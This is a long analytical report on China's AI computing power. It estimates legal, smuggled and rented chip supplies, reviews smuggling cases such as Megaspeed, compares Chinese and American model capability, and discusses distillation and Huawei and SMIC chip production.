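The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. It is probably too wide, because four estimates with independent errors are rarely all too low or all too high. Treating the errors as independent gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But some errors may be shared. For example, a server moved from a Malaysian data centre to China could be counted as both rented and smuggled.

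A day later, a second ChinaTalk article with the same main title approached the question from demand. Its author, who had not seen the first result, estimated how much computing China's AI industry does and worked back to the number of chips:

1. Running finished models for chatbots, businesses, surveillance and other uses keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000.
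2. Training takes 298 million chip-hours a year. A training chip supplies about 2,336 useful hours a year (four months at 80% use), so training needs about 128,000 chips.
3. Together these make about 558,000. If only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because the rest are in transit, waiting for installation or held in reserve, the total is 558,000 / 0.2, or 2.8 million.

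The match with the supply count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% in the last step is a guess based on conversations and other people's estimates. Changing it to 10% or 30% moves the answer to 5.6 million or 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle for part of the day. At an average moment, about 237,000 chips are running models and 34,000 are training them. Dividing the total of 271,000 by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

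A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a possible third check, a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the figure is for 16-bit operations, the usual unit in Chinese official statistics, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the supply count of 1.8 million inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000 H100s, and the two estimates don't match.

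### Legal imports and the H200s that did not arrive

Before the first controls in 2022, Chinese companies bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s, or 62,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the other legal imports were chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits. The H800 added about 116,000 H100-equivalents and the H20 about 224,000. The H20 figure represents almost 1.5 million chips and understates their usefulness for running models.

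By rated speed, Chinese-designed chips add more computing power than legal imports do. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, some of it from dies that TSMC made for front companies. Alibaba's chip division is second with about 70,000. These counts are fairly reliable because they draw on company reports, but it is much less certain whether the chips reach their rated speed.

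Licensed H200s could have changed this in 2026. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of this computing power to come from H200s, 25% from Huawei chips, and the rest from chips smuggled in or made abroad illegally for Huawei. A B300 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so the forecast implies about 440,000 H200s.

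H200 imports were between a tenth and a fifth of the forecast. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated in November that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. Nvidia's accounts suggest a somewhat higher number. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. That would buy about 89,000 chips at the $27,000 each that IFP report, though some may not have crossed the border yet.

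The main obstacle to H200 imports was the Chinese government, which restricted them to reduce dependence on American technology. The US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and IFP reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January. But AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for the Chinese government's approval. Letting them in would increase the compute inside China by about a third. American controls therefore don't explain all of China's compute shortage in 2026. The orders do show how much the earlier controls had restricted supply, since Chinese companies wanted to buy more compute at once than the whole country had.

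More H200s for China could also mean fewer chips for American buyers. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s would delay about 75,000 newer B200s, which use the same scarce memory, so the United States would lose 1.7 times the compute that China gained. China would still narrow the gap in relative terms, because its gain of 100,000 H100-equivalents is almost 4% of its total compute, while the American loss of 170,000 is about 1% of the US total.

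### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Nobody publishes sales figures for smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) made an early estimate this way. Its median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, but the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends this work to the end of 2025 and estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate based on chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains with one based on chips for sale in China.

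The first estimate starts from public allegations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of the November scandal, where an Nvidia audit could not find chips equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

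Epoch AI then adjusted these numbers in three ways. Some of the chips may never have reached China, so it counted between half and all of the Supermicro servers and allowed that Megaspeed may have smuggled nothing. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so it kept about 80% of the total. Most smuggling probably goes unnoticed, so it assumed the known cases were about a quarter of the real total.

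A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation starts with three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases, which come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by a detection rate of 0.25 gives about 610,000, not far from the median of 530,000 in Epoch AI's full simulation. The detection rate affects the result most. The simplified total is 1.5 million with a 10% rate and 190,000 with an 80% rate. The rate is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

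For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. The number of chips per seller is much less certain, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 a year. Epoch AI also added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The medians of the two estimates are close, but the ranges are so wide that this agreement is only weak support for either.

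ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 uses the CNAS estimate for 2024 and a similar model for 2025, so it is not independent support. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed a smaller share. One more big smuggling case could change both numbers a lot. News of the Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

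Customs records provide some evidence of smuggling that does not depend on smugglers getting caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of roughly $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 each. That is a quarter of Epoch AI's total, through Malaysia alone, though some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

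### Is 1.5 gigawatts the same answer?

SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published *No Red Flags*, gives a figure that sounds much bigger. Its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from the firm's model of where every AI chip is made and where it goes. Nanos and colleagues explain that far more chips leave the manufacturing countries than data centres outside China seem to have installed.

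This approach avoids guessing a detection rate, but if SemiAnalysis overlooks a data centre in Texas or a full warehouse in Taiwan, the chips there also appear to be missing. Outsiders can't easily check for such omissions because the firm sells the full model to subscribers.

Nanos and colleagues present some public trade data. China reports 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this gap is less suspicious than it sounds, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are better evidence, because servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

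Converting gigawatts into H100-equivalents requires assumptions about which chips they were and how much power each needs. Including its share of the server, networking and cooling, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 about 2 kilowatts:

- **All H100s:** 1.5 million kW / 1.4 kW is about 1.1 million chips, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents.
- **All B200s:** 1.5 million kW / 2 kW is 750,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, that is 1.7 million.
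- **Equal numbers of both:** about 880,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

If SemiAnalysis counted only the power the chips themselves use, these totals would be about twice as high. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a figure of up to 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt each. A B200 uses roughly that much without the rest of its server, so one kilowatt per chip is probably too little for a working data centre.

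On the middle assumption, SemiAnalysis's figure converts to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's 660,000 but still within Epoch AI's range. Much of the difference may arise because Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. The $11 billion of trade in 2026 would amount to 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Adding these to Epoch AI's count gives about 1.3 million, close to SemiAnalysis's figure.

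So the two estimates agree if smugglers moved about as much compute in 2026 as in 2024 and 2025 combined. This is plausible but far from proven. The $11 billion figure also comes from SemiAnalysis. Rising memory prices have probably made servers more expensive, so the same money would have bought fewer chips.

### Nvidia's account and the Megaspeed case

Grunewald notes that Nvidia's Huang spent years insisting there was no evidence of chip smuggling. In October 2026, after banned chips were found in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia instead called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

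At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

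"A drop in the bucket" is a fair description relative to Nvidia's business. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI compute but about a third of the compute inside China, and the share inside China matters more for judging the controls.

Chips are hard to count even in a known case such as Megaspeed's. Grunewald reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia's audit found only about 86,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia and Megaspeed are right, the simplified version of Epoch AI's estimate falls from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100-equivalents.

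Other reporting suggests that Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled through 2025 may be too low. Grunewald cites The Information's account, from two people who know a former Megaspeed executive, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. A single network would then account for about half of that estimate. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

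The case also shows how slowly enforcement works. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed the next month. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June. The matter has since become a criminal investigation, but no charges were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The two departments say prosecutors have charged seventeen people in other cases with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Such charges may deter some sellers, but they come after the chips have been smuggled.

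It was hard to tell whether Megaspeed was smuggling chips, partly because it had a legal reason to buy so many. It rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. A large order from a little-known company could therefore have been for either smuggling or lawful rental, and officials had to find the servers to tell which.

The Supermicro case was easier to interpret. Grunewald points out that the servers a Bangkok company received would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

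### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. ChinaTalk adds up known projects, most of them in Southeast Asia, then multiplies the total to allow for unreported ones. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The four largest American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute served Chinese customers.

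*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) instead sets upper and lower limits on how much Chinese companies could have rented. King started from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracted those in China, those owned by companies that don't rent them out, and those that American AI labs use. That left an upper limit of about 9 million. Reported deals give a lower limit of 670,000. King thinks the actual number is probably near the lower limit, and ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million is not far above it.

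The time signals take to travel to and from China probably does not prevent Chinese developers from using these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it does. During training, the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same data centre, and only data and results need to cross the border. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad seem likely to be a bigger obstacle, as one reader suggested.

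The US government had little idea of the scale either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that an American agency was mapping these rentals, nearly four years after the first controls on AI chips. By December the rentals were a main concern in Congress. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Senator Scott, opening the hearing, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

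### How far does leakage narrow the gap?

Legal imports and Chinese-designed chips alone would have given China about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, one-eleventh of the 15 million in the United States. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled chips reduces the American lead from eleven times to about seven. Adding a million rented chips reduces it to about five. If smuggling and rental were both at the top of their ranges, the lead would be about three times. (These ratios slightly overstate the lead, because some of the chips that Chinese companies rent are in the United States and count on both sides.)

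So leakage has more than doubled the compute that Chinese companies can use, but they remain far behind. It also gives them better chips, which these totals don't show. Smugglers and foreign data centres supply H100s and Blackwells, whereas legal imports are mostly weakened or old designs and Huawei's chips run on immature software. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, so even a modest flow of top chips could cover much of that work.

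The gap has probably widened again in 2026. At the pace of late 2025, the five largest designers would add about 18 million H100-equivalents to the world's stock in a year, and China would need 2.5 million to keep its 14% share. Licensed H200s supplied fewer than 100,000, smuggling perhaps 600,000 to 700,000, and Huawei about 500,000 if it kept up its pace. Rentals would have had to more than double to make up the rest. King projects that the compute China owns in 2026 will be less than 5% of the American level. That looks too low given ChinaTalk's figure of 12% for the end of 2025. Even if China added nothing, the American stock would have to reach 36 million H100-equivalents within a year for the ratio to fall that far.

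Rented compute is also the easiest part of China's supply for Washington to remove. Patel and colleagues, who oppose a broad ban on rentals, argue that the United States can monitor what Chinese labs do on these chips and end their access almost instantly. Under the November rule, large existing rentals will need licences from February. If BIS refused every licence and data centres complied, the American lead would return to about seven times. The smuggled chips would stay in China, where they can run for years, although Nvidia will not service them when they break.

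## Does a shortage of computing power hold back Chinese AI?

The United States has at least five times as much computing power as China, yet its best models are only months ahead. According to Epoch AI data that run to December 2025, the most capable model has been American at every point since 2023. The best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

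### How far behind are Chinese models?

These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Averaging the tests would treat easy and hard ones alike, so the index estimates how difficult each one is. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it assumes that a model's result on a test depends on three numbers:

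expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D is the capability needed to score 50%. The slope s measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A program finds the values that best fit all known results, so a model doesn't need to have taken every test. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

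A gap can look larger in points than in months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed models by four months, or 8 points. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The four-month figure is the time since a closed model first had the same score, so it understates the gap just after the leaders have jumped ahead.

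In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own paper conceded three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking skill to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI's British counterpart, which has less reason to favour American models, got much the same result. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that it found open models four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

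The choice of test matters a great deal. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 7% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 47% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 47% |

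The gap is larger on PortBench and ExploitBench, and the main reason is probably that the first two tests have become so easy that they no longer separate strong models. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train for it. This could explain part of the larger gap on PortBench, but the gap is just as wide on ExploitBench, which is public.

Percentage comparisons of models' scores therefore need care, because the scores can be close while the weaker model still fails at much of the hardest work. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise says the distance between the top models "has closed almost completely".

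Moonshot, another Chinese developer, revived the debate in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). scaling01 found it only about six weeks behind on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis that favours everyday coding and office tasks, but it was four to five months behind on the ECI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, however, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

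All these comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public did not get a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, until June. For more than three months, tests of public models missed the most capable American models. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said the gap "may in fact be widening" for this reason, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The gap between internal and public models may have grown since. NetEase's weekly AI review (2026) reported in December that Anthropic had delayed its next model over safety.

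By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That was about ten points above scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3, or nine months of progress at the usual pace. Chinese developers have kept releasing models since then, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 in November and MiniMax's M4 in December, so the gap is probably smaller now. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) still said the lag could be up to nine months. Five to nine months seems a fair estimate for public models, and counting unreleased ones would add a few months.

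### How compute turns into capability

Computing power limits the size of a training run. The number of operations in a run is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments from which the model learns. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. More operations allow a larger model or more data, and both improve results in a fairly predictable way. But the returns diminish, so each equal gain in capability requires multiplying the compute.

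Training computation alone is a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as many operations to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Grok 4 scored only two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is less than two months of progress.

Much of the difference between developers arises in experiments, before the final training run. Researchers test an idea on small models, then on larger ones, because some methods work, or fail, only at scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that most of the compute at AI labs goes to experiments, and that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on them than on final training runs. A developer with a tenth of the compute has to test fewer ideas or test them at a smaller scale.

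The third use is running finished models, for customers and as agents that work through long tasks by themselves. Models also run during training, when they learn from their own attempts at problems. Running a large model takes a lot of fast memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 H100s. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s has about 20 terabytes of memory and fast links between the chips, so it could run a much larger model.

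Revenue from customers also funds further research. According to Gao (2026), a weekly technology review for Caijing, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, which would have covered about one day of that spending.

### Which uses suffer first?

Chinese companies put their big training runs first when computing power is short. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that ByteDance and Tencent planned to save their Nvidia chips for training and run finished models on Huawei's. Since final training runs need only a small part of China's compute, a shortage mainly affects experiments and customers.

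Chinese developers describe the same problem. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to next-generation research. In index.vn's *Former ByteDance engineer says China's AI industry remains far behind the US*, an engineer named Zhang said Google could complete a full round of training in three months, while ByteDance needed six. If so, ByteDance has half as many chances a year to learn from its mistakes. Zhang also blamed poor data and weaker infrastructure, so chips may not account for the whole delay.

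These people have a motive to complain about chips, because a shortage is a more comfortable explanation for falling behind than bad decisions. But they are sometimes optimistic. In June, after GLM-5.2 did well, Tang predicted that China would match Anthropic's top model within the year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*).

Training an AI model no longer requires Nvidia chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) notes that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. The model became one of the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This weakens any argument that depends on Nvidia chips in particular, though Meituan still needed many chips.

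### Can better methods replace chips?

The best-known example of an efficient Chinese model is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It came close to matching OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value as investors reacted to R1.

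DeepSeek did reduce its computing needs, using several methods. Its model activates only a small share of its parameters for each token and saves memory by keeping a compressed record of earlier text. In training, it produces several answers to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need a second model to predict its scores.

R1 is still weak evidence that compute doesn't matter. OpenAI had shown four months earlier that reasoning models worked, so DeepSeek had less searching to do. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to ten times as many chips. And it trained R1 on H800s, which the first version of the controls allowed, so we can infer little from R1 about the tighter controls that followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not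 money.

Efficiency gains help China catch up only if Chinese developers benefit more from them than American developers, which Epoch AI doubts. Scarcity pushes Chinese developers towards riskier ideas that save compute, but companies with plenty of compute developed reasoning models and most other major advances, and some advances work better at larger scale.

### Learning from stronger models

Copying a rival's model helps the follower more than the leader. A developer can collect a stronger model's answers and train its own model on them. People in the industry call this distillation, though the term strictly means learning from the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every possible next token.

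Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, takes surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of output from its R1 model to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capability severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

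The US government has made similar accusations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. It suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results are consistent with the accusation. This is plausible, because American models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. But Moonshot may simply have cared more about coding than about hacking.

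Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, only works if the developer can use the other model. The developer also has to do its own trial-and-error training to get reliable reasoning. American companies could therefore lengthen the gap by keeping their best models private or blocking bulk collection of answers, even without restricting China's access to chips.

### Does adoption matter more than the best model?

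Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain most from a major technology by spreading it across the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he traces America's rise in the late nineteenth century to its many trained mechanical engineers, who put new machinery to use across industry. Being first with an invention mattered less. On this view, a country gains little from a seven-month lead in the best model if its companies use AI badly.

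Many people think the argument favours China. Gul describes the country's AI industry as more concerned with practical uses than with reaching human-level AI first. Releasing models with open weights also helps, because companies can adapt a model without paying its developer. Foreign data centres can run it on their own chips, so China's chip shortage matters less to customers abroad, but the developer gives up much of the revenue. Ding is less optimistic and has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

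Chips do not yet seem to limit adoption in Chinese factories. Xinhua's review of AI in November (2026) reports that 34 leading factories had built over 1,000 industrial agents and used more than 300 million tokens a day. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. MiniMax's M4 activates about 66 billion parameters, according to Ifeng's *MiniMax M4 launches* (2026), so the factories would need:

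300 million × 2 × 66 billion = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

Two or three H100s could do this at a tenth of their rated speed. Even if each factory used 300 million tokens, about 80 H100s would be enough.

Agents for office work could change this completely. If 100 million people each had an agent that processed 10 million tokens a day, the agents would need almost 8 million H100s by the same calculation, nearly three times China's total compute. Reusing stored results would lower the number considerably, but adoption on that scale would still compete with research for chips. So compute still matters under Ding's argument, even though the race for the best model matters less.

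### Why is the model gap so much smaller than the compute gap?

Most of the puzzle disappears once compute is measured in time. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold each year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Both are rough guesses from past trends. Together they make training 12 times as effective each year. A rival with the same methods and a fifth of the compute will reach today's American level when its own effective compute has grown fivefold. In general:

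lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(12)

| American compute lead | Lag with equal methods | Lag if distillation saves the rival two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 6 months |
| 30 times | 16 months | 11 months |

The observed average lag of seven months is well within this range. The compute gap is larger between individual developers than between countries, because dozens of Chinese companies share China's chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If Chinese and American developers used equally efficient methods, a tenfold compute lead would produce a lag of eleven months, about four more than observed. To make up the difference, Chinese developers would have to get 2.3 times as much from each chip as their American rivals, which distillation could plausibly provide.

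The formula also implies a limit to what chip controls can achieve. Each doubling of the American compute lead adds only about three months, and even a hundredfold lead gives less than two years. While progress stays this fast, a fixed compute advantage can't by itself keep China behind for decades. It can still matter a lot in the short run. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, so AI that is seven months ahead can complete tasks more than three times as long.

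### Telling compute apart from talent, data and copying

Factors other than compute clearly affect how good a company's models are. Google had more compute than any other company, yet scaling01 found its models behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. Talent is one likely reason for such differences. It probably favours the United States overall, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay. Worse data would also hold Chinese developers back. Copying can explain why the gap between American and Chinese models is so small, which differences in talent and data can't easily do.

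We can't separate these causes well with the evidence so far. Epoch AI thinks the compute ratio has stayed roughly constant, and so has the model gap. That fits the view that compute sets the gap, but a constant ratio doesn't show what would happen if it changed.

The next year should provide better evidence, because US restrictions on rented chips take full effect in February 2027. If compute is decisive, the gap should grow over the following year or so, and the developers who relied most on rented chips should slow down most. But halving China's relative compute would add only about three months to a gap that has already varied between four and fourteen months. A change that small would be hard to detect, so the time developers take between major models may be a better early sign.

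Chinese developers may be keeping up mainly through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. If so, their models should fall behind within one or two releases once American companies succeed in blocking it, even at developers with plenty of chips. Models that stay private offer a cleaner test. If Chinese developers match one of them on the usual schedule, without access to its answers or to those of a similar model, distillation can't have been the main thing keeping them close.

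## How many AI chips can China make itself?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, according to median estimates by Epoch AI. The gap in computing power is much larger, with 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei produces roughly four-fifths of the compute from Chinese chip designers, so the Chinese total is only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

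Nvidia's lead of about 25 to 1 over Huawei comes from making both more chips and more powerful ones. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips (5.9 million / 1.5 million). Its average chip is equivalent to 3.9 H100s (23 million / 5.9 million), which is 6.6 times Huawei's average of 0.59 (880,000 / 1.5 million). Multiplying 3.9 by 6.6 gives about 26.

Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end of its range for Nvidia, Huawei's output would be only 6% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia kept its late-2025 pace, it would ship about 12 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and its lead over Huawei would be about 13 to 1. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia is higher because it accounts for the switch to newer chips, including Rubin, which has over twice the rated speed of the best Blackwell.

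Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates how many of each type Huawei can make with the memory available. The compute figures below are based on the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Low-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
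| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's older 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100 and the newer 950 only 0.5, mainly because the 910C has much larger logic dies. The 950 compares better with the H100 on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 processes no faster than 8-bit ones. This probably explains why Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200.

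The $12 billion revenue forecast in that article is hard to reconcile with 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion. That leaves $5.6 billion for the other 1.18 million chips, or less than $5,000 each. Either those chips are very cheap or Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million this year.

### Printing the logic dies

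SMIC makes the 950's logic dies with N+3, the third version of its 7 nm-class process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the closest wires in an N+3 phone processor are 32.5 nm apart, center to center. The closest wires are 36 nm apart in the processors Intel now sells that use 18A, its newest process.

If the wires and the gaps between them are equally wide, each wire is about 16 nm across. Immersion DUV can print features as small as about 36 nm in one exposure. Even splitting the pattern between two exposures would not be enough, so SMIC has to use more elaborate multipatterning.

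SMIC's N+3 process has more closely spaced wires than Intel's 18A, but that doesn't make it a better process. Ahmad and Wagner call the wire spacing comparison cherry-picked, because N+3's overall density only matches that of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, adds that N+3 is slower and less energy-efficient than modern processes. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also finds it well behind commercial 5 nm processes.

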